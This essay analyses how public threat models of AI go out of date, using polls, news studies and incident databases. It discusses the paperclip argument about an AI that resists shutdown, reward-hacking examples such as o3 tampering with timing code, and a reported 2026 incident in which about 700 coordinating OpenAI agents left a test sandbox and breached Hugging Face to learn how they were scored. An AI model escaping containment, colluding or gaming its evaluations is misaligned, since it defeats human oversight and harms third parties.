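# How quickly public threat models of AI go out of date, and why

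## What a public threat model is and how to tell when it is out of date

A threat model is a description of who or what could cause harm, how, to whom, on what scale and when. Computer security engineers write threat models to decide which attacks to defend against. Ordinary people have them too, though they usually don't use the term and leave some parts vague. Someone who expects software to take over most office work within ten years has a threat model of artificial intelligence (AI), and so does someone who expects a machine to turn on its makers. The public threat model of AI is the one found in polls of ordinary people and general news coverage, and it may differ from what specialists expect. Since about 2015 it has included superintelligent machines that escape human control, mass unemployment, fake videos of politicians, self-driving cars that kill pedestrians, police facial recognition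 software that misidentifies people, and chatbots that harm vulnerable users.

A threat model is out of date when its cause, mechanism, victim, scale or timing no longer fits the best current evidence. This matters for policy as well as polling. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of the ways a society could adapt to AI risks will only work if the public knows about and supports them. People who have the wrong victim or mechanism in mind will presumably support the wrong precautions.

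### The five parts

One example is the fear that a deepfake will decide an election. A deepfake is video, image or audio generated or altered with AI that appears to show a real person or event. The table lists the five parts of this fear, each with a hypothetical finding that would make that part out of date.

| Part | The fear, filled in | A finding that would make this part out of date |
|---|---|---|
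| Cause | A foreign government | Most of the fakes come from local supporters |
| Mechanism | Voters believe a realistic video released days before the vote | Voters spot the fakes but begin to doubt genuine recordings |
| Victim | A candidate and the electorate | Most fakes target private individuals |
| Scale | Enough votes to change a national result | Effects are too small to detect |
| Timing | The next general election | Convincing fakes arrive several elections later |

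Any one of the five parts can be wrong while the other four are right. An error in timing alone corrects itself eventually, but people who have the wrong victim in mind will keep watching over the wrong group however long they wait. Asking whether a fear was "justified" is therefore too coarse, because a fear can be right about the technology and badly wrong about who gets hurt.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, break dangers down in a similar way in order to count them. They specify a subject at risk, an opportunity for harm, a countable event and a timeframe. Their measure of scale is the number of such events among those subjects in that period. Many public fears are too vague to break down this way, which is one reason they are hard to prove wrong.

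### Measuring attention

The best evidence of changing attention comes from trend questions, which pollsters ask in the same or nearly the same words over several years. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) includes one, dating back to 2021, about concern and excitement over AI.

Poll questions also differ in how much they suggest to the respondent. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll that used prompted questions, giving Americans a list of possible consequences of AI. In that poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 62 percent thought it very likely that people would come to depend on AI to decide things for them. We can't tell from these figures whether respondents had ever thought of AI as a hacker before they read the list. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans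 an unprompted question, which they answer in their own words: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In February 2026, 29 percent named government or politics, 20 percent named immigration and 11 percent named the economy in general. An unprompted question is a better test of salience, meaning how much attention an issue gets, because AI has to compete with everything else on people's minds. But it can miss a worry that is widespread for years without being anyone's top national problem.

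News coverage is a second measure. The number of articles about any AI danger tends to rise because journalists are writing more about AI in general, so researchers often use each danger's share of the total instead. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share over time, which can fall even while the number of articles about that theme grows.

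How pollsters find their respondents matters as much as what they ask. A probability sample gives every member of the population a known chance of selection, while an opt-in panel takes anyone who signs up, and its results can be far from accurate. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed. Much of the research on attitudes to AI has this weakness. Dreksler and colleagues drew on AI SHARE, a database built by a Purdue University laboratory and several other universities, which contains 1,872 English-language survey questions about AI from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. Among the surveys whose sampling they could classify, only 18 percent used probability samples,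 and 43 percent recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

### Measuring risk

A risk indicator measures the danger itself, separately from the attention it gets. Examples include official statistics on employment or fraud, and safety records such as the crash reports that companies file with regulators. Mengesha and colleagues rank the options by how much confidence they deserve. Direct measurement from an authoritative source ranks highest, followed by estimates that combine several partial sources, and then surveys that ask experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate.

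Nobody keeps an authoritative record of most AI harms, so researchers turn to incident databases. This creates a circularity problem, because the two best-known databases rely on news reports. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts AI with aviation, where American law requires the industry to report accidents. No such duty covers AI in general, so the database holds "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough to reach the popular or research press. A research assistant assembled much of the initial collection from the first three pages of Google results. The OECD's monitor works at a larger scale. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models pick out incidents from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. The OECD working paper on media attention uses the same monitor, so the same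 articles can be used to measure harm in one study and attention in another.

The direction of the resulting bias is fairly predictable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that people report more incidents when AI attracts more public attention, and that coverage of individual incidents may later decline as AI becomes routine. A news-based count could therefore rise and fall even if the underlying danger stayed the same. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow-building harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce an event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented. The databases are still useful for learning how a harm comes about, since a single well-documented case can reveal a mechanism, but they are much less reliable for judging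 the scale or timing of harms.

An example from Mengesha and colleagues shows how inaccurate a count of reported incidents can be. They examined how often AI chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users came to them for support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But the number of harmful conversations those entries described rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries summarized problems across whole platforms. Their own estimate, based on OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, rose from about 2.4 million harmful conversations to about 4 million. Because the total number of conversations in which users sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million, the share that went wrong fell from about 60 percent to about 33 percent.

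These numbers are rough. They assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the paper gives only a 59 percent probability to its conclusion that use is growing while harm per use is not. Total harm and harm per use should still be kept separate, because one can rise while the other falls, and only the first bears on the scale of a threat model, while the second bears on how dangerous the product is to any one person.

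### Two ways to compare attention with risk

The simplest comparison is a lag, measured in time:

lag = date attention changed − date the risk indicator changed

In an invented example, losses from voice-cloning fraud double in March 2024 and the share of adults who worry about it doubles in January 2025, so the lag is 10 months. If the share had doubled in June 2023 instead, the lag would be −9 months, meaning that worry rose before losses did.

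The hard part of calculating the lag is fixing the dates. An analyst has to decide beforehand what counts as a change, and polls can only place a change somewhere between one poll and the next. If pollsters in the invented case asked their question only every January, the worry could have doubled at any point between January 2024 and January 2025. The lag would then be anywhere from −2 to +10 months, so nobody could say whether the public was early or late.

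The other comparison concerns content. Attention can arrive on time and still go to the wrong danger, a mismatch known here as distortion:

distortion ratio = share of coverage ÷ share of recorded harm

A ratio of 1 means that a danger gets coverage in proportion to the harm it does. All the numbers in the next table are invented. In this example, there are 1,000 articles about AI dangers and 500 actual cases of harm, and a news-based database records 100 of those cases.

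| Danger | Articles | Actual cases | Cases in database | Ratio using actual cases | Ratio using database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots injure workers | 400 | 50 | 40 | 40% ÷ 10% = 4 | 40% ÷ 40% = 1 |
| Software wrongly stops welfare payments | 100 | 250 | 25 | 10% ÷ 50% = 0.2 | 10% ÷ 25% = 0.4 |
| Everything else | 500 | 200 | 35 | 50% ÷ 40% = 1.25 | 50% ÷ 35% = 1.4 |

The robots get four times their share of coverage relative to actual cases. This distortion doesn't show up in the database because the database is built from news reports, and journalists covered most of the robot injuries but few of the stopped payments. Compared with the cases in the database, the robots get exactly their share of coverage. The same circularity affects the lag. If the risk indicator consists of news reports, it will tend to jump in the same month as the coverage, and the lag will shrink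 toward zero.

A high ratio is also not always a mistake, because the calculation gives every case the same weight regardless of severity and includes only harm that has already happened. For a danger with no recorded cases, such as human extinction, the denominator is zero and the ratio is meaningless, so we have to rely almost entirely on expert judgment.

### Concern about AI since 2021

Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and then stayed about level, at 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026.

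Pew Research Center's poll dates place the jump between mid-December 2022 and the end of July 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about two weeks before the December poll began. That poll, at 38 percent, was probably too early to show the full effect. The rise followed the release, but the polls were more than seven months apart, so they cannot separate the effect of using chatbots from the effect of reading about them.

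Pew changed the wording after 2021. The original version used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with an explanation that these learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. The change cannot explain the jump, because Pew used the new wording both before and after the jump.

The flat stretch is more surprising, because between 2023 and 2026 AI went from chatbots that mostly answered questions to agents that use tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 51 percent of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Yet Pew's measure of concern stayed within two points, roughly its margin of error.

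Part of the explanation is that age groups within the total moved in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 percent. The question also gives people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 no way to report being far more concerned in 2026.

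"Flat since 2023" is a fair description of Pew's question, but it is too strong for American opinion in general, because some other polls moved more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts the share who think AI does more harm than good at 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share expecting more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, partly because fewer people had no opinion. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows no significant change between early spring and summer 2026 in the share who expect AI's impact on the US to be negative. Most respondents were the same in both rounds.

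Levels are even more sensitive to wording than trends are. Roser compared five probability surveys from 2026, which differ widely. One is from ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026).

| Survey, 2026 | What it asked about AI | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
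| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

All five questions drew more negative than positive answers, so the direction looks secure, but the size of the gap seems uncertain. Where there is no middle answer, the positive share is far higher and the negative share only somewhat higher. This suggests that many people in the middle lean positive when they have to choose, although the questions differ in other ways too. When Quinnipiac University asked about each feeling separately, 80 percent said they were concerned about AI and 35 percent said they were excited, so at least 15 percent were both. Depending on the question used, a writer could defend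 saying that 39, 52, 57 or 80 percent of Americans worry about AI.

Leaving out the middle answer when reporting a poll can mislead readers. Dreksler and colleagues mention a British survey in which 43 percent thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28 percent saw more risks, and 14 percent saw more benefits. A report that gave only the last two figures would make Britons sound twice as likely to be pessimists as optimists, and would omit the largest group.

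The record is also short and heavily American. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in April 2025, in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, that they knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI, even in the United States. They mention one question that goes back to April 2015, about whether thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy, but such questions are rare. Germany had a detailed monthly tracker from 2020 to 2024, and British government surveys cover parts of the period since 2019. For earlier years, the evidence is mostly one-off polls and news archives. Even a question whose wording never changed would be hard to compare across years, because the meaning of "AI" has changed. Respondents in 2021 heard about programs that recognize speech and pictures, and by 2026 many respondents were using chatbots every day.

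## Rogue superintelligence, 2014 to mid-2026

The fear of a machine that escapes human control is much older than modern AI, but its best-known recent version comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that would far outperform people at almost every kind of intellectual work. Bostrom argued that such a machine could be dangerous without being hostile to people. In his most famous example, its designers give it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It could make more paperclips with more metal and energy, and none if someone switched it off, so a capable enough machine would have reason to take over resources and prevent its own shutdown. Humanity would die as a side effect. The argument works for almost any goal that leaves out something people care about.

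Two celebrities took the idea to a much larger audience. The entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI our biggest existential threat in October 2014, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The threat model that reached the public looked roughly like this:

| Part | The fear in 2014–15 |
|---|---|
| Cause | A single machine far more intelligent than people |
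| Mechanism | It pursues a badly specified goal, and its makers can't correct it or switch it off |
| Victim | Everyone |
| Scale | Human extinction, or permanent loss of control over the future |
| Timing | Uncertain, probably decades away |

Bostrom's own account was more careful. He also discussed futures with many competing machines, and the experts in the surveys he cited gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by about 2040. The simpler version had the advantage of resembling films people had already seen.

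### Thirty years of the New York Times

The fear had been growing in the news before Bostrom's book came out. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found more than 8,000 and paid three crowd workers to label each one. The workers rated how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with *Ex Machina* and with Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in *Terminator*.

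The share of AI articles that expressed this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years the study covered. One example from 2009, five years before *Superintelligence*, describes a group of computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. Horvitz had helped to chair that group, so he was studying coverage of a debate he had taken part in. By 2015 the newspaper was explaining why "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" were worried.

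The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control across thirty years, or about eight a year, so the 1980s baseline must rest on a handful of articles. Fast and Horvitz also used a lenient rule, counting a concern as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about 80 percent of the labels were correct. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41 percent of the real cases. The direction of the trend is more believable than its size, especially as an automatic classifier they ran on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 showed a similar rise.

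Loss of control was still a minor theme in coverage of AI, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

### What Americans told pollsters

The earliest useful poll is from spring 2015, a few months after Hawking's warning. Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) found 44 percent of Americans very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Among college graduates, 28 percent were worried, compared with 54 percent of people with no education beyond high school. Worry did not vary substantially with how much respondents had heard about recent AI developments, which suggests that many were not reacting to the news.

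Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question in late January 2023 and got 55 percent. The margins of error were 3.1 points in the first poll and 5.7 in the second, so the rise of 11 points is probably real. Only the existential question showed a clear increase in pessimism about AI's effects. The share who thought AI would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72 to 73 percent, and the share who expected more harm than good went from 42 to 41 percent. The polls were nearly eight years apart, so nobody can tell from them whether worry climbed slowly or jumped after the release of ChatGPT, two months before the second poll.

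The polling company YouGov has more often asked a similar question, about how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first put it to 20,810 adults on April 3, 2023, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Critics objected that the question just before it had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll a few days later, which removed that cue, asked about other causes of extinction too, and let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46 percent were concerned.

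The table adds the later readings, including one from late 2024 that MarketingProfs reported, two that YouGov (2025) compared, and the spring 2026 figure from YouGov's *AI* (2026).

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% |

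The recent polls have margins of error of about four points, so the rise between March and June 2025 is barely large enough to be convincing by itself. The climb from 36 to 45 percent over about sixteen months is harder to attribute to chance, but it only returned concern to its level three years earlier. Whether concern appears to have surged or stayed the same therefore depends on whether the series starts in 2024 or 2023.

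YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, and its results by age conflict with those of Monmouth, which used a probability sample. In YouGov's second April 2023 poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older. In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, 46 percent of those aged 18 to 34 were worried, compared with 61 percent of those 55 and older. Opinion among the young could have changed in ten weeks, but a difference in who answers the two polls seems more likely. The YouGov trend is still useful if that difference stayed about the same over time, but I would put less weight on its age breakdowns.

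### Why many people worry but few put AI first

In the same month that 46 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. After weighting, about 4 percent picked AI and 42 percent picked nuclear war. AI came last of the five named causes, also behind climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic.

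These results are compatible because people can express concern about every danger when they rate each one separately, but can pick only one as the most likely cause. In YouGov's April poll, one in ten people said they were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes on its list, including alien invasion. If everyone thought nuclear war was the most likely cause and AI the second most likely, nobody would pick AI, even if everyone was worried about it.

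Naming a danger also makes people more likely to say they are worried about it. Before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 66 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race. Anyone concerned about the second should also be concerned about the first, so at least 23 percent gave inconsistent answers. In early 2026, YouGov found 41 percent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and a few weeks later 45 percent said this about AI. Naming the danger may have raised concern here too, but a four-point gap could easily be chance.

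"Concerned" is also vague. Rethink Priorities pointed out that it could mean the respondent thinks extinction is likely, thinks it would be terrible, or actually feels anxious. When the organization asked about these separately, the percentages were lower. Only 9 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. Seventy-two percent said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about negative effects of AI of any kind.

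More recent polls show the same gap. In August 2025 YouGov let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16 percent chose AI while 55 percent chose nuclear war. The 16 percent doesn't show growth from the 4 percent of 2023, because respondents in 2023 could choose only one cause.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June 2026. In it, 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, only about 2 percent both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. That is roughly one in fourteen of the people who expected extinction, which is hardly more than the share among voters in general.

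One reading of this is the headline's, that respondents "don't care." Another is that many of them agree with the belief when a pollster suggests it, and perhaps mean it, but connect it to little else they think or do. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, makes the related point that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect in their own lives, and that opinion can move quickly once they do.

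### The statement of May 2023

Public warnings about extinction peaked in the spring of 2023. In March, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on the largest systems for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). These warnings now had the support of the people building the technology, which they had mostly lacked in 2015.

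TIME magazine printed "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an opinion piece by a long-standing critic of such warnings, gives other examples, including a Guardian article on worst-case scenarios for AI that drew five times as many readers as its companion article on best-case scenarios. According to the opinion piece, the tone of the debate later moved from threat to opportunity, and campaigners began to talk about national security instead of extinction. This shift fits the dip in YouGov's series, but a list of memorable headlines isn't enough to establish how large the peak was or when it ended.

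The statement can't have created the high level of concern, because earlier polls had already found it. Monmouth's 55 percent came four months before the statement and YouGov's 46 percent the month before. Business Insider reported another earlier poll, by Reuters/Ipsos, in which 61 percent of American adults said AI was an existential threat to humanity. In July 2023, a YouGov poll showed 1,001 voters the statement's exact wording, and 70 percent agreed. It is easy to agree that something should be a priority "alongside" other things, though, because respondents don't have to say what should rank lower.

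Eighteen months later YouGov's figure had fallen to 36 percent. Pew Research Center's measure of Americans' concern about AI in daily life stayed about level over the same period, so the decline seems to be specific to concern about extinction.

### Did the warnings fail?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not mobilized the public and are unlikely to, for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage most easily with dangers they can connect to their own experience, which they cannot do with a machine takeover.

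Their evidence includes search data and an experiment. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the May 2023 statement and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with news stories about suicides involving chatbots. The search evidence is weaker than it looks, because "AI extinction" is a specialist's phrase, and someone frightened by the TIME cover might well have searched for something else.

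In the October 2025 experiment, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, chose the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of six among respondents aged 18 to 24.

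This method measures preferences between messages well, but a theme's rank doesn't show whether its messages persuade anyone or move them to act. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One badly received line about an AI therapist greatly lowered the average for mental health, and a better-written warning about extinction might have done better too. The authors all work for advocacy or campaigning organizations, and they designed the study to help campaigners choose which messages to use.

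I find the first of the three psychological reasons the least convincing. If people turned away from messages because they mention death, they would also turn away from messages about nuclear war, which tops every list of extinction fears above, and about the suicide of a child, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite as the story that finally got the public's attention. They reply that nuclear war has Hiroshima and Nagasaki behind it, and that any parent can imagine losing a child. That is a good reply, but it explains the difference entirely by personal experience, so the avoidance of death is no longer needed as an explanation.

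A survey at a Harvard event in March 2026 also gives some evidence against the idea that most people can't engage with the subject. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a talk by Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if development went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. However, the audience had chosen to attend an event about the book, Soares was both a speaker and one of the people running the survey, and nobody checked whether the respondents did anything afterward.

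The paper's argument contains two claims, and later polls fit the second better than the first. The first was that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. This was already doubtful when the paper appeared in November 2025, because YouGov's figure had risen from 37 to 43 percent earlier that year, and the 45 percent of spring 2026 makes it harder to defend. The second was that extinction warnings had not turned AI into an issue people would act or vote on. This looks right up to June 2026, when The Argument found that 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, but the worries they expressed were largely about jobs and the economy.

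We can't tell from any of this what effect the warnings had, because we have no comparison group of Americans who never heard them. The warnings may also have influenced legislators and company executives directly, rather than through public opinion.

### What researchers expected

The expert forecasts that the public had to keep up with were themselves changing. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Each survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by about 2061. The date had barely changed by the 2022 survey, which put it at about 2060, but a year later it was 2047, 13 years earlier.

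These dates depend heavily on how the question was phrased. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, which ought to be nearly the same thing, and the answer was 2116, almost 70 years later. The shift between surveys is better evidence than any one date, because AI Impacts used the same wording each time.

The typical researcher came to expect powerful AI sooner, but estimates of the danger changed much less. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. In 2023, a more specific question asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median among the 1,321 researchers who answered it was also 5 percent, but Kestin and Soares note that the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean was so much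 higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

Even the shortened timelines may have been too long. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

### Which parts aged

Assumptions about timing aged worst. In 2015 the computer scientist Richard Scherl reasonably reassured readers of Monmouth University's poll that there was "still a huge gap" between machines and human-level intelligence. By early 2026 that reassurance was out of date, but much of the public still seemed to expect slow progress. That spring YouGov asked Americans how AI compared with professionals at various tasks, and how it would compare in ten years. For creating software, 34 percent thought AI was already better than professionals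 and 37 percent thought it would be in ten years. The figures were 26 and 28 percent for scientific research, and 47 and 45 percent for translation. Medical diagnosis showed a larger increase, from 22 to 31 percent, but on most tasks respondents seemed to expect little change by 2036.

These answers are strange given that 45 percent of respondents in the same survey were concerned about AI ending the human race. Fear of superintelligence apparently doesn't depend on expecting AI to improve much. For many people it may be closer to a general unease, with a scenario taken from films, than to a forecast.

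The assumption that the threat would come from a single machine has also become dated. In the 2015 picture, one system, probably in one laboratory, would cross a threshold before any other. Since then, several competing companies have released a series of models, which are sold to the public as everyday products and increasingly work as agents. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18 percent of Americans said they used AI tools at least daily. If people lose control of AI, it now seems more likely to involve many copies of widely used systems than one isolated machine, and in that case isolating one machine would be the wrong precaution. One company could still pull far ahead of the others, so I wouldn't call the single-machine scenario refuted.

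Bostrom's concern that an AI would pursue a badly specified goal has mostly held up. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race. In 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by interfering with the code that timed its program. Nobody was hurt in either case, but both systems showed the problem on a small scale by pursuing what their training or test rewarded instead of what their makers wanted.

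Kestin objected at the Harvard event that language models learn from human writing, and so may be better placed to interpret what people want. This weakens the version of the paperclip story in which the machine takes its instructions too literally and misses their point. It does much less to answer the worry that a system could understand its makers perfectly well and still act on something else that its training had rewarded.

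Loss of control is the hardest part to judge, because nobody would be left to record the worst outcome. By mid-2026 no AI system had come close to taking permanent control from humanity, and the victim and scale in the 2015 picture remained predictions. In YouGov's spring poll, 80 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, a milder worry that was already more common than the fear of extinction. But before the agent break-ins of July 2026, people who feared that AI would act against its makers' wishes could point to few widely known real events and mostly had to argue from thought experiments.

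## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the polls that followed

That changed in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit security flaws, and had switched off the model's guardrails for the test.

The news came out in stages. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) gives the early dates. On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI system had breached some of its systems, but it didn't yet know which model was responsible. On July 21 OpenAI admitted that the system was its own. An outside investigation followed on August 26. In September the Australian government learned that, in a separate case, an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data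 portal in June. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

People can only react to news they have heard, so July 21 is a better dividing line for the polls than the date of the break-in. Several pollsters had asked Americans about AI in the months before, and several asked again over the next ten weeks. These polls are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on the fear of losing control of AI, because the evidence changed suddenly and in public. But there is no control group, since everyone could read the same news.

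### How the break-in differed from the 2015 picture

The first accounts described one agent. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), published in Scientific American on July 22, reported that an autonomous agent had escaped confinement and targeted Hugging Face. Willison wrote the same day that the model had broken in to steal the answers to its test.

The first public version of the story was out of date on both cause and mechanism within five weeks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, rather than getting the answers.

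| Part | The fear in 2014–15 | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A single machine far more intelligent than people | About 700 agents working together |
| Mechanism | It pursues a badly specified goal, and its makers can't correct it or switch it off | The agents leave a test environment, apparently to learn how the test scores them |
| Victim | Everyone | One company |
| Scale | Human extinction, or permanent loss of control | A breach of some of that company's systems |
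| Timing | Uncertain, probably decades away | Less than twelve years after the warnings |

The 2026 break-in can be seen as a small instance of the mechanism behind the 2015 fear, in which a machine seeks power as a means to another goal, though the cause was different. Bostrom's paperclip maker would seek power to make paperclips, and the agents broke into a company because this seemed useful for getting good marks on a test. The break-in still fell far short of the old fear, because information about scoring does not give agents lasting control, and by July 21 the two companies were already cleaning up together.

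There is also a reasonable case for not changing one's mind much. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task and removed the safeguards, so the break-in is weaker evidence about how a product with its safeguards on would behave. But OpenAI had not asked the agents to attack a real company, or hundreds of them to coordinate. Those parts should worry people, and they differ from what people who feared a single superintelligence had in mind. If opinion stayed flat after July, that wouldn't by itself prove the public had failed to notice something.

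### The questions that match

Convincing evidence of a shift would require the same question, asked with the same answer options before and after July 21, and a change larger than the margin of error. If two polls each have a margin of 3.3 points, the margin for the difference between them is about 4.7 points, so smaller changes can't be reliably distinguished from sampling error even when everything else matches.

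Pollsters asked about the pace of AI development more often than any other topic. The first poll in the table, from May, found 71 percent of Americans worried about the pace. YouGov asked what it called a similar question about three weeks later (YouGov, 2026) and again in late July, just after OpenAI's admission (YouGov, 2026). The September poll comes from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, and uses a probability panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives its fieldwork dates, and *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) gives the full set of answers.

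| Fieldwork, 2026 | Pollster | How it described AI | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 9–11 | YouGov | Pace of development "moving too fast" | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| May 29–June 1 | YouGov | "Advancing too quickly" | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| July 25–27 | YouGov | "Advancing too quickly" | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| September 24–28 | AP-NORC | Developing "too fast" | 64% | 27% | 8% |

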